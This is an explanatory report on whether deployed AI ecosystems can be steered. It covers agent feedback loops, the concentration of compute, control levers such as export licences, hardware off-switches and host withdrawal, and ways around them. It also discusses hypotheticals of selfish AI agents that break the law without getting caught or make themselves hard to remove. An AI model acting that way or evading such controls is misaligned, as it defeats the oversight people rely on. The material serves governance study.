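# Can Deployed AI Ecosystems Be Governed? Feedback, Intervention and Control of Compute

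## What a deployed AI ecosystem is and what steering it means

A deployed AI ecosystem consists of the AI systems in use at a given time and the users, firms, tools and markets they act on and respond to. No one owns it, and people would define its boundaries differently. Making each model safe before release is not enough to govern the ecosystem, because much of what happens depends on how systems, people and companies react to one another afterward. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how far anyone can steer it and who should have the power to try.

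An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. For example, a purchasing manager at a small furniture maker might tell an agent to find a cheaper supplier of hinges and place an order. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A language model does the planning, and ordinary software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

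The manager's agent software comes from one company. At each turn of the loop, it sends text to a model on servers that a second company operates and a third may own. Using a model through its provider's or a cloud company's servers is called hosted access, and the operator can limit it or cut it off. The agent searches suppliers' websites, checks the furniture maker's accounts and emails a request for a quote. At one supplier, another agent replies under instructions from the sales department, and the two agents exchange offers until they agree on a price.

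| Link | Who can change it | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The manager | The manager, if the product has a stop control |
| The agent software | Its developer, through updates, permissions and approval steps | The developer, or the employer by withdrawing the agent's passwords |
| The model | Its provider, by retraining it or filtering its output | The provider, by closing the account or withdrawing the model |
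| The servers | The cloud company | The cloud company, by refusing service |
| Websites, email, accounts | The owner of each | The owner of each, by blocking the agent |
| The supplier's agent | The supplier and its software vendor | The same two, but not the buyer |

A court or regulator might order any of these parties to act, but would still have to work through them. Several entries in the table are weaker in practice than they look. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents from public information. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Website owners have to recognise agents to block them, but only seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers for that purpose, and six explicitly imitate an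 ordinary Chrome browser. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have undocumented stop buttons, though a user who needed one quickly would first have to find it.

### Feedback, emergence and self-organisation

The hinge order is a chain with two ends, but an ecosystem also has loops, in which an effect alters its own cause. In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, an AI developer gains customers, spends the revenue on compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI), produces a better model with it and gains more customers.

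Balancing feedback is a loop in which a change causes a response that reduces it. For example, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports that when 32,000 employees at Cisco, the network equipment company, began working with agents, costs rose with use. Cisco now gives each manager a budget for tokens, the units of text by which AI providers commonly charge, and managers can switch off an agent that brings no return. Greater use therefore raises costs, which leads the company to reduce use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which about 20 percent of respondents said operating costs had constrained their AI use.

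A feedback loop settles if each turn shrinks a disturbance and runs away if each turn amplifies it. After ten turns, a change is about six times as large if each turn multiplies it by 1.2, and about a tenth of its original size if each turn multiplies it by 0.8. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, associates stability with a mixture of reinforcing and balancing feedback, and instability with either one alone. That seems too strong, because a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature with only balancing feedback. Delay usually causes instability in a balancing loop, as when the hot water in a shower arrives late and the person has already turned the heat up too far.

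Behaviour is emergent when a whole system shows it but its parts do not show it separately. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment in which Larooij and Törnberg filled a minimal social network with language-model agents, with no human users or recommendation algorithms. Rival echo chambers still formed. An echo chamber is a property of a group, so inspecting one agent would not have revealed it.

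Self-organisation is order or coordinated behaviour that arises from many local interactions without a central plan. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, point to an experiment in which populations of language models settled on shared social conventions without anyone coordinating them. Self-organisation overlaps with emergence but is not the same. A mechanical watch tells the time, which no cog can do alone, so its timekeeping is emergent in a weak sense, but the watch did not organise itself because a watchmaker planned every part. The difference matters for governance because a planned system has a planner whom someone can contact.

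An intervention is an act meant to change how a running system behaves, from adjusting a rule to shutting the system down. For example, if the furniture maker's agent starts ordering ten times as many hinges as needed, its developer can intervene by blocking all purchases above $500 unless a human approves them.

### Four loops in deployed AI

Developers collect users' ratings of a model's answers, train the next version towards the answers users preferred, and then collect ratings of that version. This feedback loop is balancing when users mark down mistakes, because training then reduces the mistakes. It can also be reinforcing. If users reward flattery, each version flatters a little more, and users who dislike the flattery stop using the model and rating it.

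Competition selects products because buyers choose among agents and developers copy what sells. The next round of products then resembles the winners, even if nobody wants the overall result. If buyers prefer agents that interrupt them less often for approval, a developer who keeps the approval steps loses customers, whatever that developer thinks about safety. The products also change the market they compete in. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

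Models also learn from other models' outputs. Generated text goes onto the web, developers' crawlers collect it, and the next models train on it. Darius and colleagues describe two cases. If people correct false statements before the text returns to training, quality can hold. If crawlers take everything, errors accumulate in both the web and the models. They infer these outcomes from how the loop works, without measurements. A developer who filters training data carefully would fall somewhere between the two cases.

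Finally, agents react to agents, as the two in the hinge deal did. This loop can run much faster than the others because it does not depend on a new training run or a change in market share. The usual precedent is the flash crash of 2010. According to the SIPRI essay, escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute collapse of the US stock market, at a cost of about $1 trillion. Prices recovered most of the fall the same afternoon. The essay also describes a hypothetical spiral between two states' cyber agents, one attacking and one defending, in which each becomes more aggressive in response to the other. The programs of 2010 did not contain language models, so the crash is good evidence of how fast such a loop can run but a weak guide to how present-day agents would behave.

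### What a steering attempt needs

Suppose sales agents at many hinge suppliers begin to match one another's price rises, and someone wants to stop it. That person needs a goal, a way to observe the system, a way to intervene, the authority to do so, and enough time. Any one of these can be missing even when the other four are present.

The goal is hard to define because lower prices and independent pricing are different aims, and a population of agents could achieve either one without the other.

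Observation is harder because each supplier's log shows only one agent responding sensibly to a competitor's price. The pattern is visible only when the logs are combined, and no single company holds them all. Reid and colleagues note more generally that some outcomes have no single point of failure. Even one firm's records may be incomplete. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, ten give detailed traces of their actions, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit.

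The technical means to intervene and the authority to use them often belong to different organisations. A competition regulator may have the legal power to forbid the price-matching but no way to stop the agents directly. A model provider whose model runs inside most of the suppliers' agents could stop those agents but has no obvious mandate to regulate hinge prices. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. At one end, a single organisation governs all the agents and can act alone. In the middle, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, as on a marketplace. At the other end, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The hinge negotiation falls into this last group unless both firms trade through a platform with its own rules.

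Hinge prices might creep up over weeks, which leaves time for people to meet. But Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among agents can cascade through a system faster than a human can intervene. The response to such a failure would have to be prepared beforehand, because nobody would have time to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do.

How much each of these requirements matters depends on what the steerer wants to do. A stop halts all or part of a running system. It requires a working switch and someone entitled to use it, but little understanding of where the system is heading. However, it ends the system's useful work along with the harm.

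A developer can change a system's behaviour while keeping its useful work by retraining the model, narrowing what the agent may do or adding an approval step. The developer needs a fair idea of what caused the behaviour, and must then check whether the change helped. Staufer and colleagues describe how this gets harder when responsibility is split. A company that sells tools for building agents cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use them, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

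Setting rules steers an ecosystem indirectly. A marketplace can require every agent to identify the firm behind it, and a legislature can require companies to keep logs. Unlike a stop, such rules can reach firms that the rule-maker has never heard of and systems that do not exist yet. But they are slow, and firms adapt to them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a working paper, argues that a regulation becomes part of the system it is meant to correct, as companies redesign products to fit the legal categories and harm moves to places where fewer people are watching. Paz therefore wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention, monitor its effects and revise it. The paper argues from the theory of complex systems and does not measure how often harm moves this way. Its argument also applies to stops, since the users of a halted agent may open another one.

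### From chip to user

How much steering is possible depends partly on who controls each part of the supply chain, which runs from chips to the cloud companies that house them, then to model weights, hosted access, agent software and users. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run it. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. If anyone can download the weights, the model is open-weight, and its developer cannot cut off people who already have a copy. A control point is a place in the supply or operation of AI where one actor can affect many systems at once. The obvious candidates are near the chip end of the chain, because fewer companies operate there.

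Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. It estimates that Google owned the most. The data don't cover some owners, so the increase is more reliable than the exact share.

Three companies also hold most of the market for rented computing. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives Synergy Research Group's market shares for the third quarter of 2026: 26 percent for Amazon Web Services, 19 percent for Microsoft Azure and 16 percent for Google Cloud, a total of 61 percent. These shares cover all cloud infrastructure, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of that, so they are a rough guide to who rents out AI chips.

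The companies that make the leading models mostly rent their computing hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and their cloud providers include Google, whose own laboratory competes with both. The estimates below are for December 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

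| Developer | Compute in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute was 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and that the leading laboratories' combined share was probably under half. Five firms own most of the chips, a partly different five train many of the strongest models, and much of the compute serves other users. The phrase "the few companies that control AI" is therefore ambiguous unless the companies are named. It is also disputed whether this degree of concentration will last.

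Hosted access looks even more concentrated. Nearly all of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A price change, an outage or a safety flaw at one provider would therefore affect many products at once, and so would a deliberate restriction. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among providers, which reduces their dependence on any one of them. The index covers prominent agents, so it provides little evidence about small agents that people run on open-weight models at home. There are many agent developers further down the chain, and millions of users after them.

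Nobody has published a count of the agents running at a given moment. The available figures measure use by people and organisations instead. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June, over six times the number in February. About half of Codex users now keep more than one task running at once, up from under a third in mid-April, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent.

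Agents that deal with other agents are much rarer. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that many had several agents but few had deliberately connected them. The exceptions were mainly coding tools that assign parts of a task to worker agents, and assistants that encounter one another through shared documents and calendars. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, about 15 percent described coordinated use of several agents at scale. That is slightly more than Reid and colleagues found, though executives may be generous about what counts as coordinated. By either account, most firms have not yet set up the hinge negotiation in its full form, with an autonomous agent on each side, and much of the argument about interacting agents concerns where present growth will lead.

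### Where the positions part

There are four positions on whether and how to steer a deployed AI ecosystem. Advocates of steering through the supply chain think a few firms and governments can direct the ecosystem by controlling chips, weights and hosted access, and should be ready to do so. Sceptics of outside control reply that interacting AI systems organise themselves and will adapt around an intervention before anyone can correct it. A third group accepts that central control might work, but fears that whoever holds it could abuse it or make one mistake everywhere at once, so they think holding back is usually wiser. A fourth group would govern the interactions between systems through identity, shared protocols, liability and market rules, and leave most individual systems alone.

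They disagree partly about values, such as how much power anyone should hold over what other people run. Much of the disagreement is factual, including whether an intervention can take effect before feedback makes it too late, how groups of agents respond when someone intervenes, and whether control of compute and weights will stay with a few actors. They also disagree about who has stopped a deployed system and by what right, and in which cases intervening did more damage than waiting would have done.

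## The case for steering through chips, weights and hosted access

Every AI agent runs on a physical chip that somebody owns, powers and can unplug. Advocates of steering AI through the supply chain therefore argue that if only a few organisations make and house the chips, a government that wants to influence millions of agents has to deal with only those few organisations.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the argument. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, disagree about which policies are wise but agree that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

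### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each unit of eight chips and supporting equipment draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 units draw about 25 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size needs permits and a large power supply, and it usually shows up on satellite images. An owner could still hide the site underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding it doesn't reveal what the chips are doing.

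Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is harder to exclude people from data and algorithms once they are published, because copies cost almost nothing to make and taking down the original doesn't remove them. The US government, for example, tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

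Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, so a rule about 10,000 chips of a given type can be checked. Sastry and colleagues rate data and algorithms as less quantifiable and human talent as the least, since measures such as citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher can do.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. To print the finest circuits, it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. When Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Newcomers can't enter quickly, because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

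Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They rate trained models high only on concentration, since few developers make the best ones, medium on excludability, and low on detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they explain why advocates focus on chips. Agents run on trained models, which are hard to detect and easy to copy, but those models need chips to run.

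### Six levers

**Export licences.** A government can refuse to let chips, or the machines that make them, go to a particular country or buyer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that export control is the most fully implemented means of enforcement, citing the US restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 on sales to China. Licensing officials see the declared buyer and destination, but the licence gives them no way to check what happens after the sale. Smugglers have re-exported chips through third countries, although Ansari cites one assessment that the controls are "mostly successful". Export licences can limit how many agents a country is able to run in later years, but they cannot stop an agent that is already running.

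Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, of which type and for how long, for billing. A know-your-customer rule, like those for banks, would require them to record the customer's verified identity, owners and stated purpose as well. They can also use software to estimate from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

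Customers can also split a job among providers. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a customer could in theory divide that into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. No provider would see anything unusual unless they pooled their records.

Location checks show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting its secret key and answering from another machine. Ansari cites one analysis estimating that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The check doesn't show what the chip is running, and the chip will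 keep working outside an approved region unless its designers also make it stop there.

**Hardware off-switches.** A government can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control some essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block would work as follows:

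1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever has the authority to license the chip.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, increases the allowance. An old licence won't work because it matches a different number.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip no longer computes correctly.

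In this design, which exists only on paper, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 once engineers add protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. That protection might multiply the transistor count several times without making it impractically large.

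How fast the switch works depends on how long a licence lasts. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down legitimate users. But if licences last a week and renewals are spread evenly, half the chips will still be running three and a half days after the authority decides to stop them. Shorter licences would speed up deliberate stops but cause more accidental ones. The switch also halts everything on the chip, whether that is a runaway agent or a hospital's appointment system.

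Existing chips might support a weaker version of the licence check. An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), would put the check in firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features, and Petrie estimated that such chips could support licensing within a year. An attacker with expensive equipment might defeat the check on one chip but would struggle to repeat the attack on thousands.

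A developer that keeps a model's weights on servers it controls decides where the model runs. It can replace or delete a version, and customers cannot keep running the model without the developer. This control depends on nobody else having a copy of the weights. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judged that AI developers fell far short of the security needed to keep out a determined state.

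A provider that hosts a model can see which account sent a request, what the request was and how the model answered. It can limit that account, disable one of its tools or suspend it. It can also withdraw a model from everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. Controlling hosted access is faster and more precise than any other form of control, and it needs no new hardware.

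The speeds in this table are rough estimates from how each lever works, since few people have had occasion to time one.

| Lever | What the operator can see | What the operator can halt | Smallest target | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Declared buyer and destination | Future supply | One buyer | Months to years |
| Customer check | Identity, chip use, likely type of work | Rented computing, by suspending the account | One customer | Hours to days |
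| Location check | Approximate position of a chip | Nothing by itself | One chip | Seconds to detect |
| Hardware off-switch | Requests for licences | All work on a chip | One chip | Up to the length of a licence |
| Custody of weights | The custodian's own copies | Those copies | One model version | Minutes to hours |
| Withdrawal by the host | Account, requests and answers | An account or a whole model | One account or tool | Minutes |

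The case for steering is much stronger if governments can combine the precise levers, which work only where the host cooperates, with the blunt ones, which can reach hosts that refuse. Suppose a regulator asks a small hosting company to shut down an agent that is breaking into other firms' computers. If the company refuses, the regulator can go to the cloud business that rents it the chips. If that business also refuses, a government with export powers can deny it new chips, and one with off-switches could stop the chips it already has. Most disputes would probably end at the first step, because everyone involved would know about the later ones. But the off-switches don't exist yet, and a host that knows this has less reason to comply.

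### Stopping new models and stopping running ones

Much of the writing on compute concerns training, the computation that produces a model. Sastry and colleagues explain that this is because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place for a long time, whereas one copy of the finished model might run on a few dozen. They conclude that rules on deployment can't be enough, since anyone trying to track every copy after release would miss many, and that governments must also regulate development.

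But a deployed AI ecosystem runs on inference. If every training run stopped tonight, the furniture maker's agent would still order hinges tomorrow. Stopping training limits which models join the ecosystem but has almost no effect on those already in it.

Control over inference is harder to achieve, though less hard than the small size of a single copy suggests, because serving millions of users takes far more than a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues quote estimates, now several years old, from Nvidia and Amazon Web Services that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of AI computing. Since a few companies own most AI chips, most of the ecosystem runs in a limited number of large data centres whose owners are known. A government working through those owners could shrink the ecosystem drastically, or remove one widely used model from most of it, but it could not be sure of finding a particular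 copy on private machines. That is a serious gap for controlling one dangerous agent, but it matters much less for controlling how millions of ordinary agents behave together.

Control over inference can also help after an accident. Sastry and colleagues suggest that investigators who can trace harmful outputs to a model could ask the company supplying the compute to shut the model down and identify who deployed it. Police already do something similar with criminal websites, going to the owner of the servers because the sites' operators are often anonymous.

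*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three sets of rules or guidelines that use training compute as a trigger, and finds that none attaches any duty to the compute used for inference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and a voluntary British code uses similar benchmarks.

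### What exists and what someone would have to build

Ansari's two reviews sort 40 mechanisms by readiness, 20 in hardware and 20 at inference. In the hardware review, from April 2026, the mechanisms available now are mostly administrative. Cloud companies can keep records and suspend customers, officials can inspect data centres and monitor their power use, and governments can restrict exports and require reports. Customer checks, a chip registry and software-based location checks need engineering but no new science.

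Off-switches that could resist a determined attacker, meters that count a chip's operations, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model all need research and new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, so a programme that started now would not cover most chips before 2032. Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically is still speculative and has no prototype.

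The hardware that an international treaty would most need is therefore the least ready. Ansari argues that it needn't be perfect. For companies and criminal groups, breaking the controls only has to cost more than obeying them. A state with specialised laboratories could defeat the controls on individual chips, but doing so for thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors could look for the damage. Ansari compares this to nuclear inspection, which aims to detect cheating but cannot physically prevent it. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect a whole production run.

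The inference review, from September 2026, is more encouraging for anyone who wants to steer systems already in use. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms rely on technology that is already in production at a major provider. This shows that the parts exist, but not that they would work as a system of governance. The ratings also assume an honest host and users of modest skill. Ansari rates no mechanism adequate against a capable state running its own models. Someone who obtains a model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards by further training, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive.

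One researcher made the ratings. A second person checked seven of the 20 in the inference review, agreed with five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. A full second check might lower the count of 15 a little. The difference between the two reviews is too large to come from such disagreements, and it favours steering through hosts rather than chips in the next few years.

### Proposals for an internationally controlled halt

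Some advocates want to combine the levers into a mechanism that could stop dangerous AI work worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button that would block any training run above an agreed amount of compute. Chips would carry limits or licences, a registry would track them from factory to user, and export controls and production quotas would give the limits legal force. Auditors would later check whether the limits had been followed. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't claim that the technology or the political will exists. Their proposal is mainly aimed at training, so most agents already in use would keep running during a pause.

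Barnett and Scher's proposal goes further. They distinguish an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to stop dangerous AI worldwide, from a Halt, which is the decision to use it. A Halt could cover deployment as well as development. It might begin as an emergency response, continue as a pause of months or years and become a moratorium lasting decades. Governments could choose to stop only some activities, and systems they judged safe could keep running. Barnett and Scher want even people who doubt the Off Switch will be needed to build it early, because the world can't improvise one during a crisis.

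Barnett and Scher leave the design open. Their paper lists about 400 research questions, including who should control the switch, how to avoid false alarms and how far AI can spread before the switch stops working. They also ask whether a US-only version would be a useful start. The US government might be able to set one up through a few companies. Barnett and Scher expect this to give time for negotiation but not to last, since other countries would eventually catch up.

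Shared control is possible in principle. Ansari describes a proposal for operating licences that all, or a majority, of a group of governments would have to sign. In a group of five, if all must sign each renewal, any one government can stop the chips by refusing. If only three must sign, stopping the chips takes three refusals, and any three governments can keep them running against the wishes of the other two. No voting rule can make a stop easy to trigger in an emergency but hard to trigger for selfish reasons. Sastry and colleagues compare shared control to nuclear weapon locks that require more than one authorised person. They also warn that each party with a veto gains enormous power, and the danger of abuse is one of the main arguments against building such controls at all.

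### The 2026 calls to pace development

In 2026 the idea gained support inside the companies it would restrain. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the software blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

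The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the developers' statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Its request is addressed to Washington and commits no company to anything. According to the statement, as quoted in Fortune, the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". This helps the advocates, because people who build these systems want the control points developed, but it also confirms that the tools are missing.

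In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that every laboratory might accept a slower pace if its rivals did too, but none can risk slowing down alone. A company that agrees to slow down needs a way to check that its rivals have done the same, and compute could help. The company can't inspect a rival's algorithms or know what its researchers are thinking, but an auditor can count the rival's chips and see how long they have been in use. Cloud companies could do a rough version of this audit with the records they already keep.

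### The objection that compute measures capability poorly

Critics object that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) estimates that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given capability about tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in three years. Ball adds that many compute thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from additional training after the main stage.

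Developers can also avoid a threshold deliberately. Ansari's hardware review describes how a company could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit. Or the company could run a modest model for longer on each problem. Ansari's inference review suggests that a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer uses more compute for inference.

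Defenders of thresholds reply that regulators use them only to decide which models to examine first. Regulators can then test those models directly, and they can change the threshold. The European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without sending the whole law back through Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the threshold whenever a new model matched the previous best with less compute.

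This reply is only partly convincing. A fixed threshold catches more and more companies that pose no unusual risk as ordinary models grow, and it misses a growing number of dangerous models as small ones become more capable. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but worsen the second, so no single number can solve both. Ball would instead regulate the leading companies, covering all their models and internal practices. That avoids the threshold problem and fits well with the rest of the advocates' case, since there are few such companies.

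A better reply is that most of these controls don't rely on compute as a measure of capability. A host can close an account without knowing how many operations went into training the model. A location check on a chip works equally well whether the model running on it is capable or poor. The objection mainly weakens compute thresholds and the pause proposals built on them.

Heavier use of inference strengthens part of the case. If a model performs better when it runs for longer, or when a thousand copies work on the same problem, its user needs more chips for each task and will usually rent them from a host. The host then has continuing influence, which it would lack if all the capability came from a single training run.

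Falling costs are a harder objection to answer. They increase the number of people who can manage without a host, even though hosts keep control over their own servers. If costs keep falling at Ball's rate, a capability that only a few companies can afford today will be affordable for thousands of organisations in about three years, well before most chips could have off-switches. The levers are therefore strongest against the newest and largest systems, in the first few years after a capability appears.

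## The case that self-organising AI systems cannot be steered from outside

Sceptics of outside control doubt that closing accounts or rationing chips can steer a population of interacting AI systems, though they accept that hosts and governments can do these things. They think such a population changes for reasons nobody chose, so removing one agent or model leaves in place the pressures that produced it. Their arguments concern natural selection among AI systems, the way institutions come to depend on AI, and the lack of any centre on which a government could act. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader could accept one and reject the others.

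### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution will shape AI systems whatever their developers intend. Two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument before criticising it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions, which don't mention genes.
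2. AI systems meet all three conditions. Many versions exist at once, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some much more widely than others.
3. Natural selection usually produces selfish traits. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or among creatures that can repay one another. AI systems far more capable than people would not be our relatives and would have little need of our help.
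4. Companies and governments compete too hard to hold this process back, so the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a furniture maker tries two purchasing agents, one with orders never to break the law and the other with orders not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, as well as some things that are illegal, so it will sometimes find cheaper hinges. Or suppose one agent is easy to switch off and another has become part of the accounts, the stock system and the supplier contracts. A manager who has to cut costs will remove the first, so over time the agents left are the ones that are hard to remove, even though nobody wanted that.

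The speed of this process depends on how long a generation lasts. Suppose agents with weak constraints start with 1 percent of a market, and in each round of products their number grows 5 percent more than their rivals'. They reach half the market after about 94 rounds, which takes nearly eight years if a round lasts a month and less than two years if it lasts a week. But if a marketplace finds and removes a tenth of these agents in every round, their share falls, because 1.05 × 0.9 is less than 1. An outside body can therefore reverse selection without understanding these agents, as long as it can recognise them and keeps removing them.

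### Breeding and wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that pet dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and rarely breed from dogs that attack people. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of conflating two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning, which Lewontin's conditions capture, includes breeding. The narrow meaning covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, and they argue that only this kind reliably makes creatures selfish.

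So far, people decide which AI systems to build and release. OpenAI's staff made that decision for GPT-5, which did not emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Engineers also copy good ideas from rival products and redesign systems from scratch, whereas textbook evolution works through small changes that pass from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich think these differences make AI development a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

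Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction, and it doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, competition among them could produce the traits he fears.

The dispute continued in 2026 with a paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary announced it in April. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argue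 that ecosystem conditions have reliably produced cheating and parasitism in decades of digital evolution experiments, even in very simple programs.

Boudry objected that they exaggerated how close we are to the second kind of scenario. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Developers have to judge a complex system by testing its behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, yet ten million uses after release would produce about 100 failures.

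Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals from the outside for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but each dog could bite only the people near it, and a breeder had time to notice the problem. A developer can release the same flawed model to millions of users in a day.

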